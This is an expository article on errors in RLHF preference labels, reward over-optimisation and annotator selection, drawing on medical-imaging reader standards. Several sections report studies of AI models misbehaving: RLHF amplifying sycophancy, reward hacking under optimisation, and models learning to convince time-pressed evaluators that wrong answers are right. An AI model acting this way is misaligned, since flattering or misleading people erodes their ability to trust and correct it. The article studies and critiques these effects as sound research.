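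Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call "systematic shift" noise, and accuracy was still 84.6% at a noise rate of 100%. The name is misleading because a coin toss decided whether each label moved one step up or down the scale. The errors therefore had no common direction, and they could weaken a preference to a tie but never reverse it. The result shows that a reward model can remain accurate when annotators are vague about the strength of their preferences, but it is not evidence that the model would remain accurate if annotators shared a bias.

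Lower reward-model accuracy does not necessarily make a chatbot much worse. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train language models directly on the HH-RLHF pairs. Flipping the preference labels on 20% of the pairs reduced the win rate against reference answers from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness. GPT-4 was the judge, and ties counted as half a win.

The damage can be greater when error rates vary between examples, as they probably do in real data. Annotators rarely miss a response that ignores an explicit instruction, but they often disagree over whether practical advice is better than sympathy. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues simulated varying error rates by giving each example its own probability of having its label flipped. They kept 5% of the labels clean and used them to estimate how unreliable the others were. Their labels were ratings of single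 responses, not comparisons between pairs.

They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, ordinary training on the spoiled labels gave an R² of −0.19. Correcting for a single overall error rate raised this to 0.10, and estimating a rate for each example raised it to 0.34. A single value of e for a whole dataset, as in the formulas above, is therefore a useful measure of label error but a poor basis for correcting labels.

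The correction also improved the language models trained afterwards. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on safety labels containing artificial errors, then used them to train Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.79 with the corrected one. On two other safety tests, it rose from 0.29 to 0.52 and from 0.60 to 0.75. These results show that bad labels can lead to unsafe behaviour, but not how much harm ordinary annotation errors do, because the errors in the experiment were artificial.

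### Removing errors that were already there

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, studied errors already present in real datasets. They compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets by training an 8-billion-parameter language model on each cleaned version with DPO and scoring its answers with a separate reward model.

The most consistent method removed a pair when more than half of a committee of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The average score rose on all four datasets, from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, with smaller gains on the other two. When Yeh and Li reversed the suspect labels instead of removing the pairs, the PKU-SafeRLHF score fell to 3.18, about half its value before cleaning.

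Deleting pairs probably worked better than reversing them because wrongly deleting a good pair loses one label, while wrongly reversing it adds an error. A committee with a shared bias will add many errors in the same direction. Some of the measured improvement could also reflect that bias, since the reward model that graded the final answers may favour the same kinds of answers as the six that chose the data. On one dataset, HelpSteer2, removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged as mislabelled lowered the score from 6.51 to 5.66.

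Wrong labels appear to do steady damage in training on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell consistently as the share of incorrect annotations rose. Losses were measurable at 20–30%, and there was no safe threshold. With half the annotations wrong, even algorithms designed to improve training ended 3.1–7.3% below the standard method trained on clean data. Of these experiments, this one most directly supports careful truthing of training data, though only where answers can be checked.

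### Errors that annotators share

None of the flipping experiments gave annotators a common bias, which would be worse than random errors. Suppose a correct answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than a flattering one. Without errors, annotators would choose the correct answer 62% of the time. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, that share falls to 56%, but most labels still favor the correct answer.

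If there are no random flips but every annotator unknowingly adds 0.8 to the flattering answer's score, that answer now leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the votes. A million labels will estimate that 57% more precisely than a thousand, but they still won't show that the better answer lost. Having more annotators with the same bias vote on each pair won't help either.

Further training can then turn this slight majority into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training affects sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In the ideal form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, β is the strength of optimisation and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A higher β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original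 model.

If a model flatters users 30% of the time before training, and flattering answers earn 0.3 more reward than correct ones, as in the example, training at a β of 1 raises the flattery rate to 37%. The rate reaches 66% at a β of 5 and 90% at a β of 10, even though annotators preferred flattery by only 57 to 43. If the label errors were random flips instead of bias, correct answers would earn about 0.25 more reward than flattering ones, and training at a β of 10 would cut flattery from 30% to under 4%. A developer can therefore optimise harder to offset the shrunken scores that random errors cause, but doing so strengthens the effect of a shared bias.

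In practice, rewards vary within each group of answers. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in flattery then depends on its correlation with e^(βr) across the model's original responses. A few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can therefore increase flattery under strong optimisation, even if flattering answers earn less on average. The change is close to zero when the original model almost never flatters, because training has little flattery to amplify.

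*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that real labels contain this bias: in an earlier analysis of human preference data, people were more likely to choose responses that matched a user's views. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This requires no new labels, but the developer needs to know which bias to look for and be able to detect it in a response.

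### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Even with error-free labels, a reward model is imperfect because it learns from a limited number of pairs. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising against such a model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score could keep climbing. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

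Gao and colleagues measured optimisation using KL divergence (K), which reflects how far the distribution of responses had moved from the original model's. The gold score initially rose in proportion to √K. They could not find an equally clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. For M preference pairs, they find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

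√min(log M, K)

More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, beyond which the data contain too little information to support it. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. Without label noise, the √log M rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gold score.

They then drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The rule still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy. This noise was relatively mild because most of the changed labels were for pairs close in quality, where a mistake matters least.

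Because √log M grows slowly, label errors and extra data both matter less than one might expect. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. If random flips affect a quarter of 300,000 labels, the table above suggests that the full set is worth about 75,000 clean labels, which lowers √log M by about 6%. Nobody has measured that 6%, which comes from combining two simplified models, but it is consistent with the small losses that Zhang and colleagues found with DPO. It also suggests that imaging-style truthing of every training pair would not be worth the money if it removed only random errors.

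This calculation doesn't account for bias shared among the labelers, because the gold model in these experiments was correct by definition. If the labelers are biased, a reward model that reproduces their judgments perfectly is still a poor target for optimization.

Later work found over-optimisation well beyond Gao and colleagues' original setting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way, even though they train no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. The survey also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score beat simpler versions on validation tests, but often did worse than those versions once developers optimised a language model against them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*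 (2026) examined simple safety tasks with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Direct optimisation reliably raised the reward, but safety failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench scores have become a weak guide for developers who want to spot a poor reward model before paying to train with it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results on seven newer tests. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard reflected less independent progress than the number of models suggested.

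Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test in which the reward model must pick the one good response out of four on most questions. They compared its scores with performance in two uses of a reward model. The simpler is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N performance was 0.87.

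The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest scorers did badly because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

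Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be worse for RLHF than a less accurate one, although it is always the best choice for best-of-N. When good and bad answers get nearly equal scores, reinforcement learning has little signal to favour the good ones. Random label errors shrink these differences, so they could slow training without changing any rankings, and an accuracy benchmark would not detect this.

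Reward-model tests seem to predict performance in use least well where the right answer depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares rankings of reward models on its personalised test with their rankings in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.14 for two older personalised tests. These coefficients appear to come from ranking only six models, so they are very imprecise. Malik and colleagues' figure of 0.87 comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers and may not hold for tone, sympathy or political balance.

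## Who is allowed to label

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct a misconception that annotators share. People who know the subject should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so it matters who does the labelling. Imaging regulators mostly qualify readers by how much training and practice they have had, and some screening programmes also test them on cases with known outcomes.

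### Counting mammograms

A medical licence alone does not entitle a US physician to interpret mammograms independently. The federal rule, published in eCFR's *Quality standards*, also requires:

- board certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of documented training in mammography
- 60 hours of documented medical education in mammography
- 240 mammographic examinations read under direct supervision in the previous six months (new specialists who pass their boards at the first opportunity may count a six-month period late in their residency).

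After that, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and earn 15 education credits every 36 months. A physician who reads too few must read under supervision again, either 240 examinations or enough to bring the 24-month total to 960, whichever is fewer.

These requirements measure experience, and a physician could meet all of them and still read mammograms badly. When the FDA (1996) proposed them, it acknowledged that there was no test of continuing competency in reading mammograms.

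The rule does require facilities to audit outcomes. Every year they must calculate three figures for each physician: the share of positive mammograms followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 patients screened, and the share of patients called back for more images. The rule sets no pass mark, and the numbers would often be too small to support one. English readers find seven to eight cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, a US physician reading the minimum number of mammograms would find about four cancers a year, and it would be hard to tell whether a low count was due to poor reading or chance.

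In its 2022 guidance on device tests, the FDA sets no minimum reading volume and no entrance test for truthers, the people who determine the correct answer for each case. It does say that the readers in the study should reflect the clinicians who will use the device, and it warns that a few readers from one clinic may not. Truthers need to be good at finding the right answer, but a panel of the country's best radiologists would be a poor choice of study readers because most users are less skilled.

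### Testing readers on known cases

Britain also tests its breast-screening readers. The NHS guidance *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme* requires them to take part in the PERFORMS scheme or an equivalent. Each PERFORMS test contains 60 difficult cases, about a third of them cancers, compared with under 1% in ordinary screening. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and the other cases have a biopsy or at least three years of follow-up. The organisers discourage trainees from taking part because the cases are meant to stretch people who already screen regularly.

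Readers see the answers after finishing a set and can compare their results with those of colleagues across the country. The organisers flag anyone who scores far below the rest, and that reader may then have their practice reviewed or be given more training.

The scores predict clinical performance, but weakly. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, the correlation between test scores and cancer detection in the clinic was 0.18, so the scores accounted for about 3% of the variation between readers. The 56 readers PERFORMS had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others.

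Part of the weakness comes from noise in the clinical figures. A reader who screened 4,500 women over the three years, the minimum for inclusion in that comparison, would find about 35 cancers. Chance would typically move that number by about six, or 1.3 per 1,000 women. The standard deviation between readers was about 1.6 per 1,000, so much of the difference between them could have been chance, which no test can predict.

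### Training pathologists for an unfamiliar task

The High-Throughput Truthing project, led by FDA scientists, is building a dataset for evaluating AI models that measure immune cells in breast tumours. Pathologists look at a small region of a biopsy and estimate the percentage of the stroma (the tumour's supporting tissue) that these cells cover.

Even an experienced pathologist can use the wrong denominator when estimating the density of immune cells in stroma. Suppose stroma fills 40% of a region and the immune cells within the stroma cover 8% of the region. The correct density is 8/40, or 20%, but a pathologist who divides by the whole region will report 8%. The project's experts put the boundary between low and moderate density at 10%, so this error would move the patient into a different category.

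*Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations for Artificial Intelligence* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study that ended in 2021. Its 27 annotators were 13 pathologists, four residents and ten people whose status was unknown. These volunteers were offered training, but nobody checked that they completed it. The annotators' estimates varied widely.

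*Development of Training Materials for Pathologists to Provide Machine Learning Validation Data* (Garcia, Elfer and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven board-certified pathologists and a translational scientist discussed 72 regions in eight one-hour sessions. The team used one batch of regions for practice with feedback and the other for a proficiency test. Pathologists must pass an online course and the proficiency test to label for the main study, which began in June 2023.

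The expert panel's estimates varied less than the volunteers' had, but this is weak evidence that the experts were more accurate. Garcia and colleagues had chosen two-thirds of the regions because the volunteers disagreed about them most, so almost any second group would probably have disagreed less. The experts also discussed most of the practice regions before scoring them. Even then, they disagreed sharply about one region. Three gave densities of 0%, 90% and 90%, and the other three thought it unsuitable for scoring.

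PERFORMS checks mammogram readers' answers against biopsy or follow-up results. A pathologist fails the High-Throughput Truthing test by disagreeing with an expert panel, and no outside evidence shows which of them is right.

### Do credentials predict accuracy?

In England, both radiologists and specially trained radiographers, who are not doctors, read screening mammograms, which makes it a good place to compare the two job titles. *Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (James, 2023) covers 1.4 million mammograms read by 224 radiologists and 177 radiographers in a year.

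| First readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7.84 | 5.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiographers | 7.53 | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| Over 10 years' experience | 7.75 | 4.8% | 17.5% |
| Five years or less | 7.71 | 5.8% | 14.9% |

The differences between the professions were not statistically significant. More experienced readers found about as many cancers as newer ones but recalled ten fewer women per 1,000. Practice may explain this, but weaker readers may also have left the programme over time.

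In a press release, RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, credited experience, focused training and schemes such as PERFORMS. The study compared readers by profession and years of experience but did not isolate the effect of training or testing, so it does not establish that either contributed. It does show that people without medical degrees can match doctors on a narrow task when both groups work in a programme with demanding standards.

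Years of experience are also different from annual reading volume, which has no agreed minimum. The US requires an average of 480 examinations a year, Australia requires 2,000 and Britain requires 5,000. The British figure began as expert opinion, without evidence that it would improve performance.

Specialist titles are also an unreliable guide in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022) asked three Polish specialists with no specific training in grading to assess 670 eyes on a five-point scale. Their kappas against the final grade were 0.52, 0.78 and 0.61, and these values are inflated because the specialists' own votes helped set that grade. Each specialist's average kappa with the other two was only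 0.31 to 0.40.

Only two of the 36 patients with more than mild disease received the same severity grade from all three specialists. When the question was reduced to whether a patient needed referral, the specialists agreed on 588 eyes, up from 385. Grzybowski and colleagues recommend training and testing graders before screening begins. This is sensible advice, although the study had no trained group for comparison.

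In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers in an Urban Teleophthalmology* (Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues, 2019), an optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retina specialist took the same training course and then reviewed 100 cases. All three considered 65 of the cases readable. Among these, the retina specialist found significant disease in seven patients, and the other two flagged all seven. With only seven such patients, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 59%.

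The readers differed more obviously in how many cases they refused to grade. The retina specialist called 3% unreadable, the optometrist 17% and the general ophthalmologist 27%. An unreadable photograph usually means a clinic visit, so using a cheaper reader can add the cost of extra visits. The study had only one reader from each profession, so we can't tell whether these differences reflect the professions or the individuals' habits.

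Liu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, who compared three people from each of four groups: retina specialists, general ophthalmologists, nurses and photographers. Only the retina specialists agreed with one another fairly well, even though the nurses and photographers had taken a two-day course. In another study, non-physicians reached moderate to substantial agreement with retina specialists after a year of rigorous training.

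Clinical skill may not transfer directly to labelling. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 members of imaging teams at Google Health for *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021). Doctors normally assess glaucoma risk using eye pressure, family history and tests of the visual field, for example, but the labelling task showed them only a picture of the retina. The interviewees concentrated more on instructing experts than on filtering out weak ones.

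It therefore seems best to choose labellers by measuring how well they do the actual task. Credentials can narrow the search, but they are weak predictors of how well someone will do once trained.

### How language-model developers chose annotators

OpenAI used performance tests to choose labelers for InstructGPT in 2022. As Coyne recounts, applicants flagged sensitive speech and ranked responses, and OpenAI's researchers checked how often the applicants agreed with them. The researchers also rated answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. The 75% agreement threshold was "soft", meaning the researchers could waive it.

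In the same year, Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return on investment as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A large crowd could offset random errors, but not biases that its members share.

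NVIDIA relied more on credentials for its 2025 HelpSteer3 preference data. It sought people with relevant education or work experience for science and programming prompts, and fluent speakers of the language for multilingual ones. Commercial data vendors now recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals for similar work.

It is hard to tell how much these choices affected reward models. Comparing InstructGPT with Anthropic's assistant wouldn't tell us, because their prompts, instructions and underlying models also differed. A direct experiment would be to have specialists and generalists label the same response pairs, train a separate reward model on each group's labels, and test both models against answers that neither group supplied. The imaging studies offer only an analogy, because they measured readers and did not train models on their labels.

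### What an agreement test removes

The analogy is strongest for tasks with checkable answers. A developer could test programmers on functions with known bugs and pharmacists on doses from published guidance, much as PERFORMS tests readers on cases with known outcomes. Even a highly qualified programmer is a poor judge of code if they repeatedly choose the broken function.

For value judgments, screening applicants by how often they agree with the designers can exclude people who are doing nothing wrong. Suppose 70% of applicants agree with the designers on 80% of test questions, and the other 30% agree on 70% of them. A passing score of 75% would exclude the entire second group.

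| Length of test | First group: share who pass | Second group: share who pass | Second group's share of accepted annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 80% | 42% | 18% |
| 100 questions | 91% | 16% | 7% |

If the questions are about software bugs, the second group is less competent and the longer test is better. If they are about how a chatbot should discuss religion, the second group may just have different values, and the longer test excludes more of its members. The scores would look the same either way, so the developer has to know what kind of question the test contains.

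Demographic quotas would not solve the problem. The developer could recruit more applicants from the second group until it again made up 30% of the annotators, but the applicants who passed would tend to be those whose views were closest to the designers'. The dataset would look representative but still miss much of the disagreement.

Selecting labelers by test score is fine if the designers want the reward model to copy their own taste. But when they claim to measure what the public wants, it introduces systematic error, because the reward model learns a narrower set of preferences than the public's. The size of this error depends on how strongly test scores are related to people's values, which the invented figures cannot show.

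### When experts are worth the money

The previous section's formula for random errors gives a rough limit on what an expert label is worth. If experts err 10% of the time and generalists 25%, one expert label is worth about 2.6 generalist labels, so it isn't worth five times the price.

On a harder question, where generalists err 40% of the time, an expert label is worth 16 of theirs, and more if the generalists share a misconception. It makes sense to send a drug-interaction question to a pharmacist and leave simple formatting comparisons to cheaper annotators. The figure of 16 comes from a calculation, so a developer would have to measure each group's error rate on a sample of its own tasks before relying on it.

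Practical accounts of imaging work suggest using experts for difficult labels. *A Radiologist's Perspective of Medical Annotations for AI Programs* recommends hiring the relevant specialists from the start because correcting poor annotations takes longer than doing them well the first time. It also describes training and checking outside annotators as major burdens. This advice is based on experience and comes without cost figures or a controlled comparison.

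Creating a good qualification test also takes a lot of expert time. At least three experts attended each High-Throughput Truthing session, so the panel spent at least 24 expert-hours on 72 regions. That is at least 20 minutes of expert time per region, compared with the 30 seconds or so a pathologist needs to label one.

However, the test can be reused for every new annotator, which favours large projects. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to an average of more than 800 prompts each. A 100-question test would have increased their workload by about 12%, even if each question had taken as long as a full ranking. Qualifying annotators this way adds much less work than having several people label every pair.

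### Competent and representative

A developer can select competent annotators and still have a representative group. They could first draw a sample of the public, then test only the skills that everyone needs for the task, such as understanding both responses and noticing when one ignores an explicit instruction. People can pass such a test without sharing the designers' views on religion or politics.

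Training with feedback, as in the High-Throughput Truthing project, would let some people who fail try again. The feedback should cover only checkable mistakes. If the developer corrected people's views on whether a joke was offensive, it would be teaching them its own preferences before collecting theirs.

Even a fair comprehension test may exclude more people from some groups than from others, perhaps because those excluded have had less schooling or speak English as a second language. The developer should record who fails, then simplify the task or recruit replacements from the same groups. Replacements only partly fix the problem, because people who struggle with long written answers may want different things from a chatbot than people who read them easily.

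Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, whose makeup roughly matches the population's, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of relevant differences. A random sample of 40 annotators has about a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If the developer needs that group's knowledge of what would harm its members, it has to recruit members deliberately. It can then give their answers less weight when estimating what the whole population prefers, and full weight when judging whether a response would harm the group.

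## Instructions, information and repeat readings

A well-chosen annotator can still give a poor label if the instructions are vague, time is short or the evidence is unavailable. The FDA's advice on testing detection devices covers similar problems, and five of the conditions it recommends for readers have a counterpart in preference labelling.

| Condition in a device study | Error it prevents | Matching problem in preference labelling |
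|---|---|---|
| Criteria written before the study starts | Readers use different definitions, or the maker picks the scoring rule that flatters its device | Each annotator decides what "helpful" means |
| Practice on cases outside the test set | Readers misuse the rating scale, or already know some test cases | Annotators learn the task on pairs that count |
| A first reading without the device's marks | Readers adopt the device's opinion | Annotators see a model's verdict before giving their own |
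| Random order of readers, cases and reading conditions | Practice or fatigue passes for an effect of the device | A response gains from appearing first or second |
| At least four weeks before a second reading | Readers remember their earlier answer | A repeated pair tests memory, not judgment |

The matches in the last column are analogies. Experiments on language-model data support some of them much better than others.

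### What "helpful" means

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference. To find it, the developer would have to interview annotators about how they understood the word, or test statistically whether groups respond differently to the same items.

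Clearer criteria can greatly improve agreement between annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people classified a set of texts, then classified them again using a codebook with sharper definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement between them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Some of that rise may be due to practice, since they had seen the texts before. Most of the recent language models in the study also agreed more with the people under the new codebook, but two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

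How detailed instructions should be can depend on what is being rated. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of long medical answers with experts' ratings. Fine-grained instructions could improve agreement on correctness, but coarse ones worked better for relevance.

When the question is about public opinion, detailed criteria carry the same risk as giving people feedback on their views. A codebook that defines "offensive" will raise agreement by replacing the public's view with the developer's, so the instructions should explain the task and let raters judge for themselves what is offensive.

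Annotators need to practise applying the criteria. The FDA recommends that, before the study, readers rate a representative set of normal and abnormal cases that excludes the test cases. A similar practice set of preference pairs would include obvious wins and near ties, so that annotators learn when to choose "much better". Labelling can still change over time after training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this.

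### Position and length

Suppose annotators favour whichever response they see second, so that it wins 60% of the time when the two are equally good. A developer who always shows the new model's response second would conclude that an equally good new model is better. Shuffling the order turns this systematic error into a random one, because the bias then helps each model equally often and each wins 50% of the time. The remaining error distorts real preferences only a little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that should win 70% of the time would win 78% when shown second and 61% when shown first, or 69% overall.

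People may not favour either position much to begin with. In the 27,734 randomly ordered entries behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. AI labellers favoured it, and one chose it more than 60% of the time.

Shuffling can't correct a preference for long answers, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears. To isolate such effects, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Reward models trained on the Skywork preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more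 of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were considerably more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The reward models may have learned this preference from reasonable votes. In a sample of their training data, when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Careful answers are often well organised, so the annotators could have been choosing the more careful answer. But a reward model is trained only on which response won, so it could have learned to favour formatting, which is easier to learn than care.

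Telling annotators to ignore formatting would not necessarily fix this, because the two features would still occur together in the responses they compare. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

### Hiding the verdict and showing the evidence

Masking an annotator means hiding which model wrote each response and how any other model rated it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of showing annotators a language model's suggestions on a subjective task, labelling quotations by theme. Annotators who saw the suggestions gave labels closer to the model's. If a developer then used those labels to evaluate the same model, the results would overstate how well it agrees with people.

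Imaging offers a way to use AI help without losing the independent judgment. When a device is meant as a second reader, the clinician records a reading before seeing the device's marks. An annotator could likewise choose between two responses, read an AI critique of both, and choose again, and the developer would keep both choices.

The FDA warns that readers in this design may hold back on the first reading because they know help is coming, which makes the device look more useful than it is. It suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the first reading, and telling the reader only once that reading is complete. The same approach would give annotators a reason to take every first vote seriously.

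Masking the source doesn't require withholding evidence. Truthers in a device study may use other information about the patient. Preference annotators also set the standard, so they should have whatever helps them find the right answer, such as the source document, a search engine or a way to run the code.

### Convincing wrong answers

Annotators who can't check an answer have to go by how it sounds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards answers for sounding right. A model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a program. People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

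They had three minutes for the question and ten for the program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
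| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The question-answering model had become better at inventing supporting quotations and keeping its argument consistent. The programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not slacking.

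The experiment has serious flaws, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model received the passage. The language model received only the beginning of it, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

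Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned step by step and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

The original human judgments still show that people short of time approve many wrong answers when those answers are convincing. They are poor evidence of whether, or how often, ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The flaw also illustrates a risk in labelling, because a person or model that judges answers without seeing the evidence can reward only how plausible they seem.

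Newer experiments don't depend on that training setup. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people AI answers, half of them wrong, and measured what share of the answers they accepted were wrong. This share was very high when people saw an explanation in the answer's favour and lowest when they saw arguments for and against it together. A developer could try the same with annotators by showing them the best case against each response.

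*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade somebody to choose a particular answer. In one analysis, flattery was associated with 1.83 times the odds of success, the difference between a 50% chance and one of about 65%. Misleading statements were associated with 1.58 times the odds. Persuaders who flattered may also have been more skilful in other ways, which could explain part of the association. Language models flattered more than human persuaders did, so flattery may sway annotators who judge a chatbot by chatting with it.

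### What search tools added to Skywork-Reward-V2

If annotators make mistakes because they can't check claims, giving them the means to check should produce a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests this directly. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on seed data. The same annotators then checked the labels on three different sets of preference pairs, with more help each time, and the researchers measured how much each set improved the model's average benchmark score.

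| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Stated criteria as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model drafted the stated criteria for each pair. The criteria covered the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, which qualities a good response should have, and how to judge that pair. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

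Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from raw human labels is smaller than that, and the 0.7-point gap between raw labels and stated criteria is only slightly larger, so the experiment is weak evidence that criteria alone help. The differences between the sets are too small to explain the full protocol's further gain of 2.1 points.

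The cause of this gain is less clear. Annotators got search engines, code execution and AI assistants at the same time, and those who look things up probably also spend longer on each pair. If they worked through the conditions in the order shown, practice could have helped too. They may also have copied the AI assistants, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because filtering pairs with language models alone added only 0.1 points in a related test.

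A Latin square, which the FDA suggests for assigning cases and conditions in reader studies, would remove some of this doubt. Three groups of annotators would each label all three sets, with a different condition for each set, so that every set appeared once under every condition. Adding a condition with extra time but no tools would show how much the tools themselves contributed.

The result also provides little evidence about matters of taste. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding or factual knowledge, where looking something up can settle which response is better, but a search can't settle whether advice should be chatty. For checkable claims, however, the result is some of the best evidence that better labelling conditions improve a reward model. It supports spending money on tools before paying for more opinions from people who can't check the answer either.

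### Asking the same person twice

Two annotators may disagree because they have different values. That can't explain why one annotator would answer the same question differently the second time, so repeat readings are a useful test of whether a judgment is stable.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

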